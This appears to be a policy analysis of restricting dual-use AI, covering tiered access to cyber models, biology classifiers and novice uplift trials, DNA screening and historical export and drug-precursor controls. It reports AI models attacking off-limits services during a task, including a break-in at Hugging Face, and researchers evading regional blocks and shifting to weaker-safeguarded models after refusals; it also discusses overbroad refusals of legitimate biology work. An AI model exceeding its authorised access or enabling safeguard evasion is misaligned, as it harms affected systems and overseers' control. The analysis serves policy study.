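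Unequal access can make a small defender worse off even if its own defences are no weaker. Large companies might use restricted-access models to repair their systems while attackers start using open-weight models to work faster. The large companies would become harder targets, so attackers would have more reason to target a hospital or school that has made no similar improvement. Total harm could still fall, but the organisations least able to recover would suffer a larger share of it.

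The newer tiers partly answer this objection. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities and individual maintainers can apply for Defense Access. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support, which it wants organisations to use within six months. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The $1 billion figure depends partly on the prices OpenAI sets for its own products, so it doesn't show how much the subsidy will improve security. Applicants may also receive no credits, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form.

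A subsidy cannot help a utility that has no staff to use the model. OpenAI plans to address this with a training pilot run by MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information among US state and local bodies, and with more than 35 products and services from security companies. Anthropic offers on-site engineers to some infrastructure operators. This help could reach some of the "trailing-edge" firms that Murphy and Stone describe, but firms that ignore ordinary updates are also unlikely to apply for a special model. Those firms depend mostly on their software suppliers, which is a good reason to give the suppliers early access.

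Volunteer maintainers have a different complaint, because many of them receive the model's findings even without access to it. Baloo mentions that curl's maintainer planned to stop reviewing vulnerability reports for a month to concentrate on development. Unrestricted access would save him little time unless the model could also reject bad reports and write patches he trusted.

Defenders outside the United States depend on decisions by American companies and officials. Anthropic has expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But the US government's June order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, OpenAI is starting its subsidies in the United States, and Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applicants together with the US government. An electric utility abroad might therefore prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can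 withdraw. If many foreign defenders make that choice, restricting American models harms them less, but American companies also lose the chance to give them the best tools first.

### Stolen accounts and misused access

A stolen account is most dangerous in the most permissive tiers, where a thief would face few other blocks. OpenAI therefore accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks by default, so a stolen access key normally wouldn't work from the thief's own computer. An intruder already inside the customer's network could still use the key. Hardware keys and network limits also don't stop employees from abusing their legitimate access, so the companies also need to monitor use.

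A model can also exceed its authority when the user has no bad intent, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. To test for this, OpenAI gave models a hard task in an environment with other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. With further safety instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. These results are encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of situation in which a model might exceed its authority, and real networks contain many others.

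Admitting more vetted users reaches more of the defenders who need help but makes the group harder to monitor. Tiered access is a reasonable compromise because most defensive work doesn't require the ability to carry out a whole attack. A company can admit many people to a broad tier such as Defense Access or Daybreak Blue at modest risk and reserve the strictest checks for those who need to write exploits. This works only if the broad tier handles routine defence with few refusals.

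### Who decides who is a defender

The R Street Institute objects that trusted access lets companies and officials give some firms an advantage over others. Glasswing's first partners included several large security companies, and a smaller competitor that had to wait could lose time and customers. The institute would rather leave access to the market. But criminal groups can also pay for a model, so selling it to every customer would remove the restriction rather than make it fairer.

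Published criteria make favouritism harder, though both companies still have wide discretion. OpenAI warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. On a support page, it also apologises for an error of its own that disrupted some users' access. Users it asked to verify again had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like it. Such a body could set common rules, hear appeals from rejected applicants, and vet each defender once for several developers. Currently, a team that wants both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Cyber has to satisfy Anthropic and OpenAI separately.

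## Biological weapons, where the case for restriction is strongest

Most of the evidence so far concerns hacking, where attacks are common and most do limited damage. Biological attacks are very rare, but a single one could kill millions of people. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and the materials to make one have become easier to get, because made-to-order DNA has become cheaper and suppliers sell standard kits and equipment.

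The case for restricting biology more tightly than hacking also depends on two claims that are each partly true: that defenders against biological attacks can't respond as quickly as defenders against hacking, and that few of them need the most dangerous knowledge.

### Patches and vaccines

Software companies can often ship a patch within days or weeks, but a vaccine maker has to design the vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to clinics. Regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was far faster than usual, but about 1.5 million people had already died of the disease.

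In practice the contrast is smaller, because many organisations leave finished patches uninstalled for months. The larger difference is that an infection can multiply while people wait for a vaccine. If cases double every week and nothing else slows them, a four-week delay makes the outbreak 16 times as large. Deaths also can't be reversed, whereas a company can restore its files from a backup.

This is a strong reason to prevent biological attacks instead of relying on the response. It is also a reason to avoid slowing down vaccine developers, since a four-week delay would do much more harm in an epidemic than in most software repairs. A restriction on virology could therefore make an outbreak less likely but more severe if it occurred.

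A temporary restriction is also less useful when defences take a long time to develop. A seven-month head start was enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but it is too short to develop and test most vaccines. Governments could use the time for measures that work against many diseases, such as improving ventilation and stockpiling masks, though these take time too.

The argument about spread applies only to contagious agents. A toxin harms the people exposed to it but does not spread from them to others, so the case for blocking toxicology is weaker than the case for blocking work on contagious viruses.

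### Who needs the dangerous knowledge

Very few legitimate users need a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Until June 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of such requests, so they probably did little to hinder researchers.

Restrictions on virology as a whole would also affect defenders. Vaccine and antiviral researchers need to know how a virus enters cells, how it escapes the immune system and which mutations might defeat a treatment, and some of this would also interest an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had designed proteins that bind tightly to chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. One target was a protein from the Nipah virus, which often kills the people it infects. Work like this could lead to a treatment, but it counts as molecular design, and requests of that kind to the public version of the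 model are routed to a weaker one.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, calls biological research "multi-use" because it serves civilian science, commerce and defence as well as offence. He adds that studying a virus that is already making people ill is not suspicious in itself, even at a military institute, since the US military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*).

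Few people need the most dangerous details, but many need closely related knowledge. Trusted access may suit biology better than hacking, because virologists usually plan their experiments months ahead and work at institutions that can vouch for them. A check that takes weeks would hinder them less than it would hinder a security team with an intruder in its network. However, they would have to enrol before an epidemic began.

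### Trials with novices

A restriction can prevent only attacks that the model would have made easier. Researchers estimate how much a model helps, known as uplift, by giving some people AI and comparing them with others who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working without instruction on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic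 sequence. The virus was one that gene therapists use.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five did so with the internet alone and four with AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption beforehand | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
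| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The forecasters overestimated both groups. Few people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result therefore doesn't show that AI was useless. The AI group grew cells successfully about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the range includes the possibility that AI did not help. The estimate does suggest that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful at laboratory work.

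The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices had little way of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what to do with one's hands. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

AI helped far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, to one condition or the other. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a little more than threefold. The paper's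 headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert results. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the novices. On a long virology problem, AI made no clear difference. Everyone working on it had received the key scientific paper, which suggests that part of AI's usual benefit came from finding the right source.

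Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce misuse goes too far. Up to early September 2025, Anthropic had used its biology classifiers only on the Claude Opus 4 models, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4. The result is therefore weak evidence about classifiers, though it is a fair criticism of the other safeguards of the time.

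They also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might stop an attacker better than a refusal, because a refused user knows to look elsewhere. But these answers would also mislead a vaccine researcher whom the system mistook for an attacker, while a researcher who was wrongly refused would at least know to try another source.

### Developers' own trials

Anthropic has run its own trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also used Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. A similar 2023 experiment by other researchers found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

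Anthropic found no uplift in its 2024 laboratory pilot, but the pilot had only eight participants and used basic procedures, at which everyone did surprisingly well. This suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people assumed. The low completion rates in the larger trial, which Anthropic helped to sponsor, suggest the opposite for harder procedures.

### From trials to real attacks

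Even with a good plan, making a biological weapon takes much more work. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all the materials, and they practised separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, complete the whole project and avoid attention. Most novices using the models of 2025 would probably have failed, whether or not the models were restricted.

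Other differences could make the trials understate the danger. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work in a group or already have training. None of the laboratory trials measured how much AI helps experienced biologists, who would make fewer of the novices' mistakes. The trials also didn't test 2026 models, and models are much better now. In a test by Anthropic, its newer Mythos models outperformed sophisticated AI systems built for proteins at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained the Mythos models for the task.

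Risk also doesn't rise in proportion to laboratory uplift. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check this judgement against records. But doubling even a small chance of a pandemic would add a great deal of expected harm, so a restriction could be worthwhile even though most of the people it stopped would have failed anyway.

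### Fable 5's biology safeguards

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it replaced its narrow biology block with a very broad one, which sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and that models could now do more real scientific work. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else".

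The wide block let Anthropic launch sooner, but it made the model less useful to people with biology questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports complaints that harmless requests were blocked and that sessions stopped partway through a task. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers also objected to the rerouting at launch.

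On 7 August Anthropic introduced the retrained classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

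The 85% figure probably describes patients' and students' experience better than biologists'. In August Anthropic applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, but in September it said the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If most fallbacks came from everyday questions, the total could fall by 85% while a virologist noticed almost no change.

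Professionals could lose a lot when access is restricted. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made its own protein designers about ten times faster at some parts of drug design. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Researchers without access have to use Opus or another tool. If that delays a new medicine, patients are harmed even when no attacker is involved.

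Anthropic's remedy is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted researchers access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards. In June the company expected some researchers to join a biology programme within weeks. By September it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, but had not yet opened the programme to the wider field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still directs life scientists who want the advanced abilities to apply to the programme. Until it grows, the restriction will apply to most vaccine and antiviral researchers.

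### Misuse before and after the change

Anthropic has published no count of dangerous biology requests before and after 7 August, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they rose. The company says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, without giving a rate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly reassuring, but the period ended within weeks of the change, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. A separate 30-day search found about 35 biological research efforts linked to what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions". Most were ordinary civilian science, according to Gounder, and there is no earlier search to compare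 them with.

The report's five biological cases show how hard it is to recognise misuse. In one, a state-funded scientist catalogued toxins from venomous animals and described the work as a search for painkillers and antidepressants. In another, a group tied to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause worse illness. Anthropic was unsure whether such cases were weapons work, although the headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes them that way. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the researchers' names and countries partly because it did not know their aims.

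The researchers had got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Koblentz says that such secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists may simply want the best tools for their careers. He would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence about the country, very little of which appears in a request to a model.

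When Claude refused the chikungunya group, the group sent its request to another AI model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether the group got an answer. Attackers in biology can evidently look for substitutes too, even worse ones, and a well-resourced group can also hire experts. Restrictions on one company's model probably work better against isolated novices than against the well-resourced groups that Anthropic cited when it widened its block.

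### Open models built for biology

Scientists also use specialised models that predict the shapes of proteins or design new proteins. Many are free to download, so no company can filter their users' requests. Leaving dangerous data out of training offers some protection, but retraining can restore much of what is missing.

These models are getting cheaper to run. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 of them about four times faster on average, in under four weeks. Anthropic released the improved code publicly. Its earlier protein design work had used up to $10,000 of computing per target, which few academic groups can afford. The company restricts molecular design on its public chat model while making open design tools cheaper for everyone, including the few who might misuse them.

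The two policies are less contradictory than they look, because specialised models still need a skilled operator and a general model can now fill that role. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 chose and ran protein design tools without human help, and did as well as skilled people or better. Blocking molecular design in Fable 5 leaves those tools available, but users can't have the model run them. This mainly hinders people with some training, since specialists can run the tools themselves and beginners couldn't use the results.

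That protection will last only until a downloadable general model can operate the tools equally well. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months comes from hacking tests, so the lag in biology may be longer or shorter. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in September that no US policy requires developers to assess general or biological models for such risks.

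### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments and companies can also intervene after an attacker has obtained advice. Many firms that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If an order looks dangerous, they can ask what it is for and refuse to fill it.

Unlike restrictions on a chat model, screening applies whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight one, and even if the customer used no AI. It is also more precise, because a student asking what a protein is has no order to screen. A supplier can ask a virologist for evidence of a legitimate project, which delays only one order, while a broad classifier interferes with every question. Screening also guards the step of obtaining materials, which the laboratory trial left out because Active Site gave them to its participants.

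DNA screening doesn't cover every order, because some suppliers don't screen, and Gounder lists it among the weak points in American safeguards. A government with a weapons programme may not need to buy from a commercial supplier. Specialised AI models can also design proteins unlike any on a list of known threats. Screeners then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do, and some of the AI tools that help them do this are themselves dual use.

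The case for a broad restriction on chat models therefore depends on the attacks it would stop that screening would miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow model restriction stops 40% of would-be attackers and screening stops 60% of the rest, for a total of 76%. Widening the model restriction to stop 50% would raise the total only to 80%, while many more biologists would lose access. Without screening, the same change would stop an additional 10% of attackers instead of 4%. Better screening would thus weaken the case for blocking most of biology, though stopping even a few more attackers could justify the lost access if one of them would have started a pandemic.

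## Earlier controls on dual-use technology

AI restrictions are too new for anyone to know their long-term results. Governments and companies have restricted other dual-use technologies for longer, and researchers have measured the effects. For example, a control on a cocaine ingredient seems to have worked for at least seven years, but encryption rules still endangered web users 15 years after the US relaxed them.

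### Weak encryption for export

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so it could keep reading foreign communications. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), it allowed weaker ciphers, such as RSA with 512-bit keys, that officials thought were good enough for everyday use but that the government could break. Designers of the software that protects web traffic therefore included "export" ciphers alongside the strong ones.

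The policy relied on the US government having far more computing power than anyone else, and that advantage shrank. Researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999 (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017, *A Messy State of the Union*). The government relaxed the rules in 2000, and a later version of the web encryption standard deprecated the export ciphers. But the code stayed in common software libraries, and many servers still supported the ciphers.

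Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains why engineers thought the leftover export ciphers were harmless. A browser and a server were supposed to choose the strongest cipher they shared. People also believed that almost no servers still offered export ciphers, and that breaking a new 512-bit key for every connection would be too much work.

The FREAK attack proved them wrong in 2015. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a browser and a server waited for the browser to request ordinary RSA encryption, then changed the request to the export version. The server sent back a 512-bit key, and a programming error made many browsers accept it even though they hadn't requested one. Researchers broke such keys within hours on rented computers. Many servers reused a key for days, so an attacker could break it once and use it repeatedly.

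Beurdouche and colleagues report that over a quarter of secure web servers still supported export RSA, and that most mobile browsers were vulnerable. OSSIR (2015) reports that 37% of servers with certificates that browsers trust supported it, and that this fell to 6.5% after researchers announced the attack. The US National Security Agency's site was also vulnerable.

A second attack, Logjam, exploited export limits on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) report spending a week of computing on each of two numbers that 92% of the vulnerable servers used, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. The flaw affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains. A third attack, in March 2016, affected 25% of popular sites, according to *The legacy of export-grade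 cryptography in the 21st century*.

These figures measure how many sites were exposed, not how many people lost data. Moussouris writes that the export rules "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation", but the FREAK and Logjam papers demonstrate possible attacks and don't count victims. The intelligence gained in the 1990s is also secret, so outsiders can't calculate the net effect. But the policy's harms clearly lasted much longer than its benefits, because attackers eventually acquired the computing power that only governments once had.

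Substitutes for restricted AI models improve in the same way, but much faster. The comparison is weaker in other respects. An attacker using FREAK wanted to force other people onto weak encryption, whereas someone who jailbreaks Fable 5 wants the strong version of the model for themselves. A company can also loosen a hosted model's classifier within a day, while nobody could recall the export ciphers from millions of servers. Lasting damage from an AI restriction would more likely come from flaws that defenders missed while using a weaker model.

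### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", largely to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections to extract or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. Members were to require export licences for products that create, deliver or operate such software, and for the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

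The control on knowledge also covered defenders. Suppose a researcher in Germany discovers how to take over a router made in California. To get the flaw repaired, she has to tell the manufacturer how the attack works, but someone could use the same explanation to develop intrusion software. Under a literal reading of the control, she would need a licence before sending her report. A company sharing details of an ongoing attack with specialists abroad would also have to wait for a licence, while the attack continued.

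In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from its controls on intrusion software. Moussouris of Luta Security, who served on the US expert group that renegotiated the rules, says the original language threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders". She doesn't say how many reports the rules delayed. The US proposed its own version in 2015, dropped it after security companies objected, and did not adopt the controls until 2021, with the exemptions included. American defenders therefore avoided most of the harm.

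The Wassenaar members corrected their mistake by exempting certain activities, even when the technical content was the same as what an attacker would use. A government can enforce such an exemption by investigating suspicious exports and prosecuting people who lie about their purpose. A classifier has to judge a request within seconds, usually without knowing who is asking. Trusted access is closer to the exemptions, but it requires people to apply, while the exemptions let someone report a flaw without applying.

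### Secrecy and the speed of repairs

Computer security also provides evidence about restricting information itself. Publishing a software flaw warns users and pressures the software's maker to fix it, but it also informs attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that publication made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Keeping flaws secret would therefore have left many of them unpatched for longer.

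Attackers respond to publication too. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that when a company patched a previously undisclosed flaw, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined. One likely reason is that a patch reveals where the flaw was. The patch protects people who install it promptly but increases the danger to those who don't.

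Many researchers who find a software flaw now tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. This gives the maker time to write a patch, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report. An AI company that gives defenders early access to a model could similarly announce when it will widen access, so that software makers know how long they have to fix flaws.

Publishing a flaw speeds up its repair only if the software's maker can work faster. The volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports were short of time, and a deadline would not give them more. A maker can repair a single flaw, but a model that finds flaws affects thousands of projects at once, some of which nobody maintains.

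### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Drug policy offers better measurements of what people do after losing access to something. Makers of methamphetamine need precursors, chemicals that become part of the finished drug. Some, such as ephedrine, also have medical uses. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply, partly by shutting down a company that was diverting precursors to drug makers.

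*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the effects were large. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. However, the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to normal within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Even so, the shortage prevented some harm. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the shortage prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. A temporary AI restriction could likewise prevent some attacks, provided that attackers don't simply postpone them.

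Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They expected the result to be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin, whose supply is less centralised. The market for AI models was also fairly concentrated when only a few companies had the strongest ones, but it becomes less concentrated each time another developer releases a comparable model for download.

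Later American laws restricted sales of cold medicines that contain methamphetamine precursors. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that state laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, reports that the 2013 study found no corresponding change in the drug's price or in how much of it people used. The laws mostly closed small laboratories, while large producers in Mexico didn't depend on American pharmacies.

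One study in the review estimates that the laws more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the US, but that imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect on price. Closing home laboratories may still have been worthwhile, because these laboratories can poison or burn people nearby. But anyone who judged the laws by the number of laboratories closed would have greatly overestimated their effect on drug use.

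### OxyContin and heroin

Methamphetamine makers found other supplies, while users of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, switched to another drug. The original pill released its dose over 12 hours, but people who crushed it could take the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a pill that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the new pill whole still got the same pain relief, so the change hindered misuse with little effect on legitimate use.

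Between 2010 and 2014, reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, while heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) tested whether the reformulated pill had caused the rise. They reasoned that if users were switching to heroin, heroin deaths should increase most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before the reformulation, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

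Heroin deaths did rise most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, starting in the year after the change. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had similar heroin death rates and trends. Alpert and colleagues estimate that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. They checked other drug policies, the recession and differences in heroin prices, and concluded that none of these could explain the pattern.

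The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. The researchers estimate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, so the pill could explain up to 80% of the increase. This calculation relies on an estimate of what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse. No such state existed, so the 80% figure is less certain than the difference between states.

Alpert and colleagues found no fall in total overdose deaths and conclude that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new pill. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion, because their estimates of total deaths are too imprecise to rule out a modest net benefit or a modest net harm. Other research is divided. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites studies that date the switch to heroin before 2010, but a gradual earlier rise would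 not explain why deaths increased so sharply after the pill changed, or why they increased most where misuse had been common.

The long-term effect could be better than the first three years suggest. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* (2024) notes that the later fall in opioid prescriptions may have prevented some new addictions, even though many people who were already addicted turned to illegal drugs. Alpert and colleagues also think the new pill might deter people from starting. An AI restriction could similarly have little effect on established criminals but more on people who have not yet learned to attack.

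The OxyContin case is a pessimistic guide to restricting AI, for two reasons. Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, whereas an attacker who leaves a restricted hosted model usually has to use a weaker one. People with an addiction also have a strong physical reason to find a substitute, while some attackers will give up if an attack becomes too much trouble. But an attacker who moves to a private model is no longer visible to an AI company, just as a person who moves from prescribed pills to heroin is no longer visible to doctors.

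### A chemical control that lasted

Producing cocaine requires an oxidising agent, usually potassium permanganate, which also has legal uses in industry. In 1989 a US law required wholesalers to record their sales of this and other chemicals and let the police inspect the records. The price of cocaine rose by 36%, but the effect lasted only one to two years. In the early 2000s American production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, grew quickly. The US added it to the list of controlled chemicals in 2006.

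This second control had one of the largest and longest-lasting effects in the review by Giommoni and colleagues. The table compares it with several others.

| Control | Main effects | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for heroin, US, 1989 | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| Potassium permanganate for cocaine, US, 1989 | Price up 36%, seizures down 28% | 1 to 2 years |
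| Methamphetamine supplier closed, US, 1995 | Hospital admissions down 50% | About 18 months |
| Sodium permanganate for cocaine, US, 2006 | Price up 100%, people using in the past year down 32% | At least 7 years |
| Methamphetamine supplier closed, Mexico, 2007 | People in the US using in the past year down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the effects on cocaine and heroin lasted longer because production sites are harder to move and there are fewer chemical substitutes. Dobkin and Nicosia expected the opposite. The number of drug producers seems to have mattered less than whether they could do without the chemical.

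The evidence for the 2006 control is impressive but not conclusive. Marijuana and heroin use didn't change when cocaine use fell, which counts against a general fall in drug use. But the studies compare the US before and after the control, so something else that affected cocaine in particular could have contributed. Giommoni and colleagues call for research on other countries that import South American cocaine, where use should also have fallen if the control worked. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* is more sceptical, describing the reductions as temporary and their cause as unclear.

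Only 14 of the 37 measures in the review were effective. A 2005 US rule covered chemical mixtures that heroin producers apparently weren't using. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules, criminal groups bought their ingredients in neighbouring countries. In Canada, hospital admissions related to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after two stages of its new rules.

A recent case suggests that cooperation between countries can help. Small Wars Journal describes a study that found that a Chinese crackdown on shipments of precursor chemicals to Mexico caused a major shock to the supply of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The US could not have achieved this by regulating only its own chemical companies, just as it can't control Chinese open-weight models by regulating only American AI companies.

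### What separated the outcomes

The crucial difference between the controls that succeeded and those that failed was whether people had a substitute to turn to, not how precisely the control targeted misuse. The new OxyContin pill was at least as precise as the permanganate rules, since patients could go on taking it as prescribed, but heroin was already on sale when the pill changed. By contrast, the 2006 rule removed the substitute that had become available after the 1989 law.

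The equivalent for AI would be to restrict open-weight models along with hosted ones. That would require agreement among several countries and would deprive defenders of the models they use when hosted ones refuse their requests. The chemical rules avoided most of this problem because a factory could keep buying permanganate as long as the seller recorded the sale. A developer can't similarly limit a downloadable model to legitimate users, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

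Chemical controls also have the advantage that chemicals get used up. A cocaine producer needs more permanganate for every batch, so a control keeps interfering with production, whereas an attacker can download a model once and use it for any number of attacks.

The permanganate rules are therefore a better precedent for screening DNA orders than for restricting chat models, because a person making a virus also needs physical material. Hacking requires no comparable material, only software and a computer. The drug cases suggest that restrictions on hacking abilities will mostly just delay attackers. The encryption and Wassenaar cases suggest that policymakers should plan from the start how to exempt defenders and how to lift the restrictions once attackers have caught up.

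## Measuring total risk instead of counting blocked requests

A count of blocked requests can greatly overstate the number of attacks prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A safety classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, for a total of 10,098. About 99% of the blocks are of legitimate requests, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time about both kinds of request.

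This happens because malicious requests are so rare that 1% of all other requests far outnumber them. We can therefore learn very little about attackers from the total number of blocks, as variations on the example show.

| Situation | Total blocks | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,098 | 99 | 9,999 |
| No malicious requests | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Twice as many malicious requests | 10,196 | 198 | 9,998 |
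| Classifier catches only half of them | 10,049 | 50 | 9,999 |
| A tenth as many false refusals | 1,099 | 99 | 1,000 |

The total hardly changes if attackers disappear or the classifier misses half of them. It falls by nearly 90% if the developer cuts false refusals by 90%. This could look like weaker protection because the classifier blocks fewer requests, but it catches just as many malicious ones.

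The percentage of malicious requests caught is more informative, but developers can't easily measure it in real traffic. The classifier in the original example lets through 989,902 requests, only one of which is malicious, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would almost certainly miss it. Developers therefore test the classifier on malicious requests they write themselves, which may differ from those of real attackers.

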